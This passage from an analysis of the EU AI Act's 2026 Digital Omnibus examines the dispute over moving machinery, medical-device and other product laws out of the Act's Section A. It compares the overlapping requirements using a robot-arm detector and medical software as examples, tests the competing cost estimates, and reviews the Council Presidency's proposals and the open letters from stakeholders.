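Denmark, Slovenia and Spain pointed to prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management that had already reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders comment on it. It would let a provider in any sector demonstrate compliance once. If the requirements were spread across the product laws, each sector would need its own standardisation process, with a separate mandate and timetable. The three governments called this ironic, since legislators were postponing the Act because the first set of standards was late. The trade union federation industriAll Europe similarly objected that reopening twelve product laws to add AI provisions contradicted the aim of simplification.

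In a reply below the article, a member of JTC 21 who represents societal interests there disputed part of Caroli's account. The member said that once a product law contained AI requirements, the standards under that law would need updating, and the industries concerned could help write the updates rather than leave the detail to the Commission. This resolves the puzzle about industry's motives. The objection about time remains, because the member also expected the transfer to mean more delay before law and standards settled how AI is treated in those sectors.

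DigitalEurope accepted that sectoral standards would need new mandates, but it expected specialists in each sector to adapt the general AI standards to their products rather than start from nothing. It also thought its opponents were overvaluing the work they wanted to protect. It expected the general standards to cover only part of the Act's legal requirements, and many of them to create no presumption of conformity. Manufacturers who would normally check their own products against standards would then have to hire a notified body, and too few notified bodies were preparing for this role. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act.

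The association added that a general standard may fit some products badly. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical-device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. A standard based on the AI Act's approach may therefore be of limited use to a company that has to apply medical-device law.

These are serious criticisms of the standards, but they do not show that a transfer would produce better ones sooner. DigitalEurope itself said the Commission would have to adopt delegated acts for each sector and then issue mandates before the committees could begin to adapt the standards. The association called the extra time "negligible" on top of the delay already planned, which ran to August 2028. That estimate was optimistic, given the missed deadline of 2025. Certification companies went to the other extreme and warned of a gap of five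 to ten years. DigitalEurope pointed out that these companies earn money from assessments, and suspected that they had assumed each sector would need an entirely new law, when Parliament had provided for delegated acts.

Parliament's twelve articles would have applied the AI requirements to products covered by EU regulations without waiting for the Commission, which counters the charge that manufacturers would have had no AI duties for years. But a standard that creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act does not automatically create one under the machinery law. Manufacturers might therefore have had the duties before they had standards they could use to show compliance, the same problem that led the Commission to postpone the rules.

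### How firmly the Commission objected

Casovan reports that the Commission did not support Parliament's clause in April. DigitalEurope attributed the objections to "parts of the Commission" and to the AI Office, which argued that the Act already let companies combine the two sets of procedures. Under the EU treaties, the Council must act unanimously to accept an amendment that the Commission opposes, so a firm objection from the Commission would have let any one government block the clause.

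However, the Commission could not easily object on principle, because in December 2025, a month after the Omnibus, it had itself proposed moving the two medical-device laws from Section A to Section B in a separate revision of those laws. Finland supported that move in its February comments but treated the wider transfer as a matter for discussion. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the proposal confirms what companies had long argued and asks legislators to do the same for machinery and radio equipment. Caroli had warned before Christmas that one exception would invite others.

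The proposal makes it hard to claim that laws built on the New Legislative Framework can never take over the AI Act's requirements. The Commission would have needed to explain why a ventilator could leave Section A but a lift could not. The proposal does not refute the fragmentation argument, however, because one exception leaves much more of the common framework intact than twelve do.

The Commission did not press the point in public. On 5 May Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, said she was "very confident" of an agreement and asked only for "a good formulation and a good text". After the deal, the Commission made a formal statement, recorded in the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026). It fully supported better complementarity between the AI Act and product law, and described the agreement as coherent with its own proposal on medical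 devices. But it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two pieces of follow-up work that legislators had given it.

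## How far the rules duplicate each other, and the Council's offer to fix it

The AI Act and EU product laws cover most of the same subjects but rarely require exactly the same work, and the overlap is much larger for some products than for others. Neither DigitalEurope nor the Council's Presidency described this quite accurately. DigitalEurope argued in April that makers of products containing AI faced two procedures that "overlap in substance". The Presidency drafted a recital for the April talks stating that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it.

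### The robot arm under both laws

TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contain no requirements specific to AI. The exception is presumably the new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from January 2027. According to its recitals, the older machinery directive had gaps on AI and robotics, and legislators meant the new law to cover the safety risks of such technologies. It is therefore the industrial product law that the AI Act is most likely to duplicate.

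The table compares the AI Act's requirements with machinery law for the robot arm's person detector, assuming the detector is high-risk. The last column compares the Act's requirements with medical-device law for software that looks for tumours in lung scans.

| AI Act requirement | Person detector on a robot arm | Software that finds tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Partly overlapping | Partly overlapping |
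| Data quality | Only in the AI Act | Mostly only in the AI Act |
| Technical documentation | Partly overlapping | Partly overlapping |
| Logging | Partly overlapping | Only in the AI Act |
| Human oversight | Partly overlapping | Partly overlapping |
| Accuracy | Partly overlapping | Largely the same |
| Cybersecurity | Partly overlapping | Partly overlapping |
| Quality management | Only in the AI Act, unless the maker chooses an assessment that covers it | Largely the same |
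| Conformity assessment | Same procedure | Same procedure |

Both laws require the detector's maker to assess risks. Under the AI Act, the maker must identify and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat this throughout the system's life. The risk assessment under machinery law must take account of software updates the maker already foresees. It must also cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, according to the annex quoted by IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. For the detector, both assessments mainly concern how often it will miss a person and what the arm will do when that happens. One analysis can cover this for both laws, but the AI Act also requires the maker to assess risks to fundamental rights and use information collected after sale.

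The AI Act requires makers to keep training data as free of errors as possible and to check it for biases. Machinery law requires the technical file to describe the data behind a safety function that relies on sensors, but sets no standard for the data's quality. A maker who trained a system to detect workers using only pictures of people in high-visibility jackets could describe that data accurately and still have a poor detector. The fault might come to light under the general duty to build a safe machine, but only if someone tested the detector on people dressed differently.

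The maker needs a technical file under both laws, and Article 11(2) of the AI Act allows a single file for both. The general description, risk assessment and test results can be shared, but the maker would have to add material on how it designed, trained and measured the AI.

On logging, the two laws require similar records for different purposes. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. Afterwards the driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions, and these data must remain available for a year, but only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. The AI Act's logs are also meant for the company that uses the system,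 which must keep those under its control for at least six months. Neither law gives the driver a direct right to see the records.

Nobody can review each decision of a detector that must react within a fraction of a second, so in practice human oversight means that someone understands the detector's limits, notices when it performs badly and can take the arm out of use. Machinery law already requires that people be able to stop a machine and, if its system is self-evolving, correct it at any time. The AI Act adds that the people overseeing the detector should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

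Under the AI Act, the maker must also state how accurate the detector is and protect it against attacks specific to AI, such as a pattern on clothing that makes a person invisible to it. Machinery law does not mention such attacks, but its duty to guard against malicious interference would cover any that endangered people. That duty covers only the product's safety, and other cybersecurity laws can still apply. One of these is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported before the talks that Parliament wanted systems that met that Act's requirements to count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules too. The Council's mandate had no such provision. Some of the overlap was therefore with a law outside Annex I, and moving machinery to Section B would not have removed it.

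The difference is larger for quality management. The AI Act requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Machinery law offers the detector's maker several assessment procedures, and only full quality assurance examines a quality system. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, point out that the AI Act does not add that examination where product law lacks it. The maker must have the system, but a notified body need not audit it. They think this is inadequate for AI whose behaviour changes or is hard to predict, because a single inspection cannot show how the company will handle a later problem. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed making the audit compulsory, which would have added work for some manufacturers in a law meant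 to simplify their duties.

The two laws also define a substantial change differently. Under machinery law, an unplanned change is substantial if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes significant new protective measures necessary. Under the AI Act, it is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. If the maker retrains the detector on new pictures after sale, the update might therefore require a new assessment under one law but not the other. DigitalEurope listed this mismatch among its objections, and sharing paperwork would not remove the burden it creates.

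### Which safety functions need a notified body anyway

Two of the six categories of machinery that always need an outside assessment involve machine learning, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The first covers self-evolving safety components, and would include a detector that the arm's maker buys as a finished module. The second covers machinery with a self-evolving safety system built in, if that system has not been on the market separately. This would include an arm with a detector that its maker developed for it, and only the detector would then need the outside assessment.

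A maker in either category needs a notified body even if it follows every relevant harmonised standard. The AI Act's classification of the detector as high-risk depends on this obligation, but the Act does not create it, so moving machinery to Section B would not have spared the maker an outside assessment.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argued that the term covers more than many engineers assume. It said most trained components would qualify, even if they stop learning before sale, because training is a form of evolution. That reading is reasonable, though Intertek would gain business from it. A narrower reading would limit the term to systems that keep learning in use.

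The amount of duplication in machinery depends heavily on how "self-evolving" is read. If a detector that has stopped learning does not count as self-evolving, and nothing else about the arm requires an outside assessment, the detector is not high-risk and there are no AI Act requirements to duplicate. On the wide reading, which counts such detectors, a great many machines could face both sets of rules, and DigitalEurope's estimates of the burden make more sense.

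For another group of machines, the manufacturer needs a notified body only if it has not applied harmonised standards. Similar rules exist for toys and some watercraft. Read literally, Article 6(1) would not make AI in these products high-risk, because the manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by applying the standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such AI is still high-risk, because Article 43(3) contains a special rule for high-risk products whose makers opt out of that assessment, and the rule would otherwise have no purpose. The Presidency adopted much the same reasoning in its offer.

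### A medical device

Medical-device law already imposes many of the AI Act's requirements. The maker of the tumour-finding software must run a quality management system, manage risks, monitor the product after sale and demonstrate its performance in a clinical evaluation. To comply with the AI Act, it would probably extend its quality system rather than build a new one. The Act would add requirements for automatic logging and direct rules on training data. A clinical evaluation might show that the software misses tumours in a particular group of patients, but it would not require the maker to examine the training data for the cause.

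Medical-device law uses the term "significant change" where the AI Act uses "substantial modification", and DigitalEurope warned that the same software update could meet one definition but not the other. It also said that after the EU replaced its older medical-device directives, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. Those figures show how expensive a new system can be when assessors are scarce, but they do not measure the cost of applying two laws at once. A transfer would also have required assessors to learn new rules.

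The AI Act relies on product law to classify devices, so it can also miss risky ones. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues note that AI in these devices is therefore not subject to any of the high-risk requirements.

Still, the case for removing duplication is stronger for medical devices than for machinery, because medical-device law already contains nearly everything the AI Act requires on quality management.

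### The relief already in the Act

The Commission had planned to avoid double assessments from the start, and said so in its 2020 white paper on AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 contains five provisions for the purpose:

- Article 8(2) lets a provider include its AI Act tests, reports and documents in the procedures and files that product law already requires.
- Article 9(10) lets it combine AI risk management with risk procedures it already runs under other EU law.
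- Article 17(3) does the same for quality management.
- Article 40 requires the Commission to ask for AI standards that are consistent with those under the product laws.
- Article 43(3) places the check on the high-risk requirements inside the product law's own conformity assessment. A notified body under that law may check both sets of requirements if it has also shown that it meets certain AI Act conditions, including on competence.

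Under these provisions, the detector's maker could keep one technical file, add AI risks to its machinery risk assessment and have one notified body examine the result.

DigitalEurope's best objection was that this combines procedures without removing any requirements. Article 43(3) includes all the AI Act's requirements in the assessment, even where they duplicate product law. Even if the machinery risk assessment has dealt thoroughly with missed detections, the maker must still show that it meets every part of the AI Act's article on risk management. A table matching the two laws' paragraphs may be enough to show this, but not where their definitions differ.

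The association's complaints about scarce notified bodies and missing standards were well founded, but they concern preparation rather than duplication. In its note of 30 April, *Preparation for the trilogue*, the Presidency accepted a further criticism, that companies were not relying on the existing provisions because they were unsure how to apply them.

The Machinery Regulation also has its own rule for overlaps, under which it does not apply to a risk to the extent that a more specific EU product law covers that risk. It is not obvious whether the AI Act counts as more specific, since it is more specific about AI but more general about machines.

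### What the duplication would cost

The most prominent figure in the dispute was DigitalEurope's estimate that the "dual-track system" would cost 2.2 million European manufacturers up to €31 billion over five years. The association's April paper attributed its numbers to "Commission methodology", in particular a study that supported the Commission's impact assessment of the original Act, but did not show the calculation. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by its director general (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), does not show it either. She put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, which comes to only €16.5 billion over five years.

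The same total appeared in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated the cost of the Act as first proposed. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also started from the Commission's impact assessment, but he counted compliance costs throughout the economy, not just in manufacturing. DigitalEurope cited the think tank's 2021 report in its press release of 7 May for a predicted fall of nearly 20% in AI investment, but did not name it as the source of its own €31 billion. Still, the total, the five-year period and the underlying study all match, so a common origin seems likely. If so, DigitalEurope's figure measures the cost of the whole Act in an early draft, not the cost of duplication for manufacturers.

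Soon after Mueller's total appeared, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called it grossly exaggerated. The paper came from CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and was written by researchers who had also written the underlying study. That study had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system, and CEPS thought Mueller had probably applied that percentage to all AI investment expected from 2021 to 2025. But the study assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost, and it allowed for companies that already did some of the work as part of normal good practice. Applying the 10% share alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.

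DigitalEurope also said that a firm with 50 employees that adds an AI safety component would face initial costs approaching €600,000 and then €150,000 a year. That is roughly €1.2 million over five years, so a total of €31 billion would imply about 26,000 such firms, or a little over 1% of the manufacturers it counted. That share could be right, but DigitalEurope gave no evidence for it.

The €600,000 figure also has weaknesses. In a joint industry letter, DigitalEurope (2026) cited it from a study connected with the German AI Association, alongside €319,000 from the Commission's impact assessment. Bonefeld-Dahl's note on the study lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, so about half of this supposedly initial cost would recur every year. By contrast, CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000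 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep, and stressed that companies with an existing system would pay less.

Other estimates vary widely. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, estimates that compliance through standards will cost small and medium-sized companies from about €200,000 a year. An analysis described on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gave €301,200 by one method and about €4 million by another, based on a share of the AI market's value. The lower figure fell to €229,444 with help from EU-funded support centres. For comparison, the European Commission expected its simplification measures for data, AI and cybersecurity together to save up to €5 billion in one-off costs by 2029.

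None of these figures isolates the cost of duplication, meaning the amount a company would save by following one law instead of two with the same requirements. Parliament's twelve articles would have kept the high-risk requirements, so manufacturers would still have paid for representative data, accuracy tests and logging. DigitalEurope had earlier presented €600,000 as the upper limit of the whole initial cost of compliance, but after the deal of 7 May it described "up to €600,000" as duplicative costs that machinery makers would now avoid.

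One of Bonefeld-Dahl's examples shows the same confusion. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects. It dropped the project after considering the AI Act's requirements, which in her account included longer documentation, evidence on bias, penetration testing and monitoring after sale. This was a real loss, since the camera might have worked better than the barriers. But machinery law does not already require most of what she listed. The new requirements themselves put the company off, and Parliament's text would have kept several of them. In June 2025, DigitalEurope (2025) had asked for a looser arrangement, in which the Commission would add AI requirements to product laws only "when necessary".

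*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) offers better evidence of trouble with overlapping rules. Based on 15 interviews and a workshop, it reports that companies struggled most where the AI Act applied alongside other laws, including those on machinery and medical devices, rather than with the Act itself. Smaller companies often could not tell which rules applied. The sample is small, and Kilian also co-wrote the study behind the €600,000 figure, so the two sources are not fully independent. Still, the finding fits the comparison of the laws better than the large totals do. It matters particularly for machinery, where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized and few have a department to work out how two laws fit together.

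### The Presidency's six proposals

On 28 April the Presidency offered Parliament six changes to reduce duplication while keeping all the product laws in Section A. Three would have applied directly to manufacturers, and the other three depended on later work by the Commission. Parliament's team seemed close to accepting the changes at one point, according to the Presidency, but finally said they were not enough.

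The Council's most ambitious proposal was a new Article 2(13), which addressed the complaint that the Act had no way to remove duplicated requirements. It would let the Commission limit any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for particular AI systems, provided that the product law protected health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement did and the limit did not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. This resembled Germany's lex specialis idea, but manufacturers could not rely on it until the Commission had adopted an implementing act naming the systems and requirements concerned.

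For the robot's detector, the best candidates would be cybersecurity and the parts of risk management that cover physical injury. The data rules would have to stay because machinery law has no equivalent. The result would have been more precise than Parliament's transfer but much less certain, because the draft empowered the Commission to act without obliging it to and set no deadline. Parliament could not have vetoed the implementing acts either. The draft also left out Article 17 on quality management, where a medical-device maker could show the clearest duplication. The Presidency added a deadline and Article 17 only after the talks had failed, and only to some of the options it then prepared.

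This proposal is also hard to reconcile with the Presidency's recital denying any duplication, because Article 2(13) would have had little effect if the AI Act duplicated nothing in product law.

Guidelines were a more modest way to address companies' uncertainty about the existing relief. The Commission would have had to explain by 1 August 2027 how to apply Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) without unnecessary duplication, a year before the rules for products began in August 2028. The maker of the detector could have learned, for example, whether one risk file was enough and how to organize it. But guidelines cannot remove a requirement or reconcile two legal definitions. The deadline would also have bound only the Commission, which had already missed its deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification.

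The Presidency proposed joint standards for manufacturers who complained that general AI standards did not fit their products. An addition to Article 40 would have required the Commission to request standards that helped manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law together, with integrated testing. The request would have been wider than Article 2(13), because it had to cover quality management and other provider duties as well as the high-risk requirements. A good joint standard could have helped a small machine builder more than any of the other changes, because its engineers could have followed one set of instructions.

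The draft required the Commission to make its request "without undue delay" but set no deadline for the standards bodies to finish the work. According to the recital, the joint standards should also build on published harmonised standards under both laws. The AI Act standards were already late, so the joint standards would probably have come even later.

The proposal on risk management would have changed manufacturers' duties directly. Companies feared that the maker of a simple safety component would have to examine its effect on every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the proposed Article 9(3a), a provider would not have had to identify a risk "manifestly not posed by the intended purpose of the AI system". The Presidency gave safety components of machinery as an example of AI that may not meaningfully affect most fundamental rights.

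In its view, the Act already covered only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so the change was mainly a clarification. The change would have spared the detector's maker from writing about freedom of expression or the right to vote. The maker would still have had to address privacy if the camera stored pictures of workers, and discrimination if the detector recognised wheelchair users less reliably. The two laws would also still have overlapped on the risk of physical injury.

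A proposed change to Article 43(3) addressed the fear that high-risk status would force manufacturers to hire a notified body. Manufacturers would have kept whatever choice their product law gave them, including the choice to rely on harmonised standards. To avoid an outside assessment, however, they would also have needed harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, covering all the high-risk requirements. They would have had the right to choose as soon as the rules applied, but could not have used it until those documents were available. The change would have helped makers of toys, watercraft and machines for which product law offers a choice, but not the maker of a self-evolving detector, for which machinery law itself requires a notified body.

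The last proposal narrowed the definition of "safety component" in response to the complaint that the Act would treat too many ordinary functions as high-risk. This was a considerable concession, since the Council had not proposed such a limit in its mandate. The proposal defined a safety function by its intended purpose, as the Commission's draft guidelines later did. It excluded much the same convenience and performance functions as Parliament's text, but AI used for them would still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

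The Presidency's version, unlike Parliament's, had no test of whether the product needed the AI to comply with safety law, so an AI detector that backed up an ordinary light barrier would have stayed in the high-risk category. The system that predicts wear in the robot arm's bearings would have stayed out, as it most likely did under the 2024 text. The Presidency said its wording would clearly reduce the number of high-risk systems, but for the robot arm it would mainly have confirmed the existing classifications.

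Two further clauses would have made more difference, and neither depended on further action by the Commission. One excluded products that needed an outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that did not affect health, safety or cybersecurity. The other made the AI Act's definition of a safety component the only one that counted for classification, which answered DigitalEurope's complaint that machinery law defines the term differently.

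After the Omnibus had become law, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani warned that narrowing the definition further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. Under the Presidency's April wording, emergency braking on a forklift would have remained a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent collisions and its failure could injure someone. Their concern applies more to Parliament's version, under which AI braking might have been excluded if the forklift's ordinary brakes already satisfied the law.

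## Whether product laws would protect people as well

Removing a duplicated rule is harmless only if the remaining law protects people equally well. The Presidency's offer would have let the Commission check whether it does, one requirement at a time, while Parliament wanted to decide the question for twelve laws at once.

### What would lapse, and when

A transfer in 2026 would have had almost no immediate effect, because the high-risk rules for AI in products did not yet apply. It would have freed manufacturers from duties that both Parliament and the Council wanted to start in August 2028. The table shows how the robot arm's person detector would have been regulated from that date, if it counted as high-risk.

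| AI Act provision | Machinery law stays in Section A | Machinery law moves and nothing else changes | Machinery law moves with Parliament's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements, such as data quality and human oversight | Apply | Lapse until the Commission writes machinery rules | Apply as machinery requirements |
| Maker's quality management and incident reporting | Apply | Lapse unless machinery law has its own version | Lapse unless machinery law has its own version |
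| Duties of the factory that uses the detector | Apply | Lapse | Lapse |
| Access to AI Act documents for bodies that enforce equality law | Applies | Lapses | Lapses |
| AI Act fines | Apply | Lapse, leaving the penalties in machinery law | Lapse, leaving the penalties in machinery law |

The dispute centred on manufacturers, but the AI Act also places duties on deployers, the companies and public bodies that use a high-risk system. The factory must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the detector and monitor how it performs. It must also inform workers and their representatives before using the system. Parliament's twelve articles set requirements for products, so they could not have carried these duties over. Workplace safety law would still have required the employer to protect its staff.

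Equality bodies would also have lost a source of information. All three institutions had accepted a version of Article 77, set out in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, that lets bodies enforcing fundamental rights obtain documents held under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority. If medical-device law had moved to Section B, device makers would no longer have produced such documents under the AI Act, so an equality body investigating a device would have had to rely on whatever other powers it had.

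Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from the Act's bans on certain practices, because Article 5, which contains them, is not among the provisions that still apply. The drafters probably did not intend this.

Somebody would then have to write replacements. If legislators moved a law to Section B without otherwise changing it, the law would lack the instruction to the Commission that the 2024 Act added to the transport laws. It might also not give the Commission the power to amend its safety requirements. Parliament's text provided both the instruction and the power for all twelve laws.

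To use that power, the Commission would have to consult experts, adopt a delegated act and give Parliament and the Council time to object. Until the new rules applied, manufacturers would have to meet the product law's general safety requirements and any AI requirements that legislators had written directly into it. General laws on data protection, discrimination and workplace safety would apply throughout.

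### The record in transport

Vehicles, aviation, railways and marine equipment have been in Section B since 2024, but they are a weaker test of what happens there than either side implied, because the instructions to the Commission had not taken effect when the talks failed. Under the 2024 Act, these instructions were due to apply from its general start date of 2 August 2026. The negotiators later brought this forward to the day the Omnibus entered into force. That was 27 July, six days earlier, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, an article from a European transport-technology partnership.

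Before then, the Commission had no legal duty to consider the AI Act when it wrote transport rules, so the shortage of such rules in April 2026 is weak evidence of how quickly it would act once it had that duty.

EU bodies had already done some work on sector-specific rules. In August 2022, two years before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission adopted rules under vehicle safety law for approving fully automated vehicles. The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system and report safety-relevant incidents once the vehicles are on the road. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

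The vehicle rules help the supporters' case because they show that the Commission can write demanding requirements for complex software under a sector's own law. But they came before the AI Act, so they cannot show that the Act's requirements on training data or bias will apply to Section B products. The aviation proposal came after the Act, but it is only a consultation, not a binding rule.

Aviation also shows how an instruction to the Commission can leave gaps. The 2024 Act attached the instruction to particular powers in aviation law but missed some, so legislators used the Omnibus to add it to seven more articles of that law. Under five of the seven, the Commission adopts implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto. Without the correction, the Commission could have ignored the high-risk requirements when using any of these powers to write rules for AI safety components.

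Moving twelve more laws would have created many more chances for such mistakes. Parliament's draft already contained a small one. In the articles amending the five directives, including the one on lifts, the AI requirements count as essential "for the purpose of this Regulation", a phrase apparently copied from the articles amending regulations. Lawyers would normally catch that before publication, but a missing power is harder to notice.

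### A guard on a metal press

Product laws protect people best against physical harm, and supporters of the exemption could fairly reply that these laws already keep unsafe products off the market. A manufacturer may not sell a dangerous machine, whether the danger comes from a weak spring or a badly trained AI system.

A metal press might be guarded by a camera with an AI system that stops the press when a hand comes too close. Machinery law already requires protection against dangerous moving parts, so the maker cannot excuse a failure by pointing out that no rule mentioned AI.

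The AI Act's rules on training data would still help, as they would with the person detector. A guard trained mostly on bare hands might respond late to gloved ones or fail to recognise a prosthetic hand. But that bias would result in an injury, which machinery law exists to prevent, and a tester could look for the fault by testing the guard with gloves.

The Presidency had conceded in *Preparation for the trilogue* that fundamental rights might hardly matter for machinery. The concession is somewhat more credible because the Presidency was defending Section A at the time.

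Nine organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, took a different view after the deal. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of their joint analysis, warns that AI in machinery can affect how fast people work, which tasks they are given, how they are monitored and whether they can challenge decisions. Machinery law was not designed to deal with these problems.

However, a transfer would have changed little for most of these systems. Software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour would still be subject to duties under Annex III. Software that speeds up a conveyor belt for efficiency is usually not a safety component, so the high-risk requirements would not have applied to it under Section A either. The organisations' concern about work pace is reasonable, but it has more to do with how the AI Act defines high-risk than with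 where Annex I lists machinery law.

### A device that works worse for some patients

The case for the AI Act is stronger when a product can treat people unequally without appearing unsafe overall, because a good average can hide a serious failure in a smaller group. In an invented example, software that looks for skin cancer in photographs finds 92% of the cancers in a trial. Nine in ten of the cancers in the trial are on light skin, and the software finds 95% of those, so it finds only 65% of the cancers on dark skin.

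Medical-device law requires evidence that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A careful assessor might ask for results by skin colour, and the maker might then have to improve the software or restrict its use, but a less careful assessor might accept the average. Under the AI Act, the maker would have to check its data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions would also have to state how well the software performs for particular groups of patients, so that a hospital could use another method for some of them.

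General equality law fills only part of the gap. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in healthcare, but it is easier to apply to a hospital that refuses treatment than to a company whose software misses a cancer. A patient would also struggle to prove that the software worked less well for their ethnic group if nobody had measured its performance by group.

Measuring bias may require data on patients' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act permits providers of high-risk systems to use such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. In the Omnibus, the EU put that permission in a new Article 4a, which does not apply to products covered by Section B. If the law covering a device moved to Section B, its maker might therefore lose both the duty to look for bias and the clearest permission to use the data needed to do so, although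 data protection law may offer other grounds for using it.

Parliament's twelve articles would have added the rules on data and bias to device law, so supporters were right that the skin-cancer software would still have faced AI requirements under the proposal.

But those requirements would have entered device law as essential *health and safety* requirements, so a manufacturer might have argued that only the parts dealing with health and safety were relevant. The argument would fail for the skin-cancer software, because a missed cancer is a danger to health. It would have a better chance if the problem were privacy, for example with an AI camera that watches for patients falling out of bed and records more than it needs to. Data protection law would still apply to the recordings, but it would be less certain that the manufacturer had to consider privacy when designing the camera's AI.

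Critics of the transfer sometimes overstated how much the AI Act protects fundamental rights in products. Some of its strongest safeguards cover only systems listed in Annex III. Public bodies and certain companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many of those systems, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions based on them. Neither rule covers software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient would have lost less from the transfer than a job applicant would lose if hiring software left the Act.

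### The letters from doctors, consumer groups and testing bodies

Before Parliament had voted, European doctors and hospitals objected to the removal of medical devices. On 10 March, CPME, which represents doctors, and HOPE, which represents hospitals and healthcare services, published their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026). They accepted that medical-device law ensures general safety and performance but objected, according to the summary in ICT&health's *CPME* (2026), that it focuses on traditional, predictable products and takes too little account of technologies such as machine learning.

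The doctors' federation made a more practical argument in a statement of the same date, saying that the AI Act sets out explicitly what notified bodies should examine in a high-risk device and gives healthcare providers legal certainty about their own responsibilities (CPME, 2026). This answers the objection that a good assessor would find the skin-cancer software's fault anyway, because an explicit rule matters most when the assessor is not especially good. On 25 March, the day before the plenary vote, the federation's general assembly adopted amendments to keep devices under the Act, according to CPME's *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026).

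Device makers were on the other side. Their trade association had signed an industry letter against overlapping rules for products already under safety laws. MedTech Europe's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026) announced the letter on 13 March. The hospitals' position is more striking, because they were asking to keep a law that would give them extra work as users of high-risk systems.

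The broadest letter on product AI followed on 8 April. HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries the names of 32 organisations and two individuals. The signatories include:

- the doctors' and hospitals' federations
- the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC
- the European Disability Forum and Equinet, a network of equality bodies
- digital rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now
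- the testing organisations TIC Council, TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab
- Laura Caroli, in a personal capacity

They called for Section A to stay as it was. Besides warning of fragmentation, they mainly argued that the AI Act covers risks that product laws do not explicitly address. For medical devices, they could cite guidance written jointly by two EU bodies, the Artificial Intelligence Board and the coordination group on medical devices. This is better evidence than a campaigner's opinion because regulators wrote it. But a law may cover a risk in general terms without mentioning it explicitly, as machinery law does with the press guard.

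The signatories were less accurate about toys. They wrote that the change would remove toys with AI safety components from the high-risk classification, but these toys would have stayed high-risk without being subject to the AI Act's duties. They made a stronger point in a footnote, quoting a recital of the new toy safety law in which legislators noted that the AI Act classifies these toys as high-risk. This suggests that legislators expected the two laws to work together.

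Many of parents' worries about AI toys may fall outside this argument. A talking toy bear's conversation is entertainment, and it would count as a safety component only if its failure could endanger a child's health or safety.

The testing organisations' commercial interest was less direct than it looks, because the product laws require most of the outside assessments and would still have required them after a transfer. Their members also see how manufacturers prepare for assessments, which gives them some authority on what product laws leave out.

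A week later, on 15 April, 41 organisations and experts signed EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026). They wanted legislators to reject the whole Omnibus, so their letter is weaker evidence of concern about products in particular. Casovan was probably referring to this letter when she wrote that more than 40 civil society organisations had also warned of deregulation through sectoral law.

On 5 May, the day before the next scheduled trilogue, a smaller group (ANEC, BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and the children's rights group 5Rights) returned to Annex I in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They opposed even limited changes to the scope of Annex I, which ruled out moving machinery alone. They also complained that legislators had no proper impact assessment for such a change.

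The four groups overstated their case when they wrote that there was "no duplication to streamline because there is no equivalence to begin with". Even if two laws are not equivalent, a manufacturer may have to show under both that it has assessed the same risk of injury. The groups' argument about training data was stronger.

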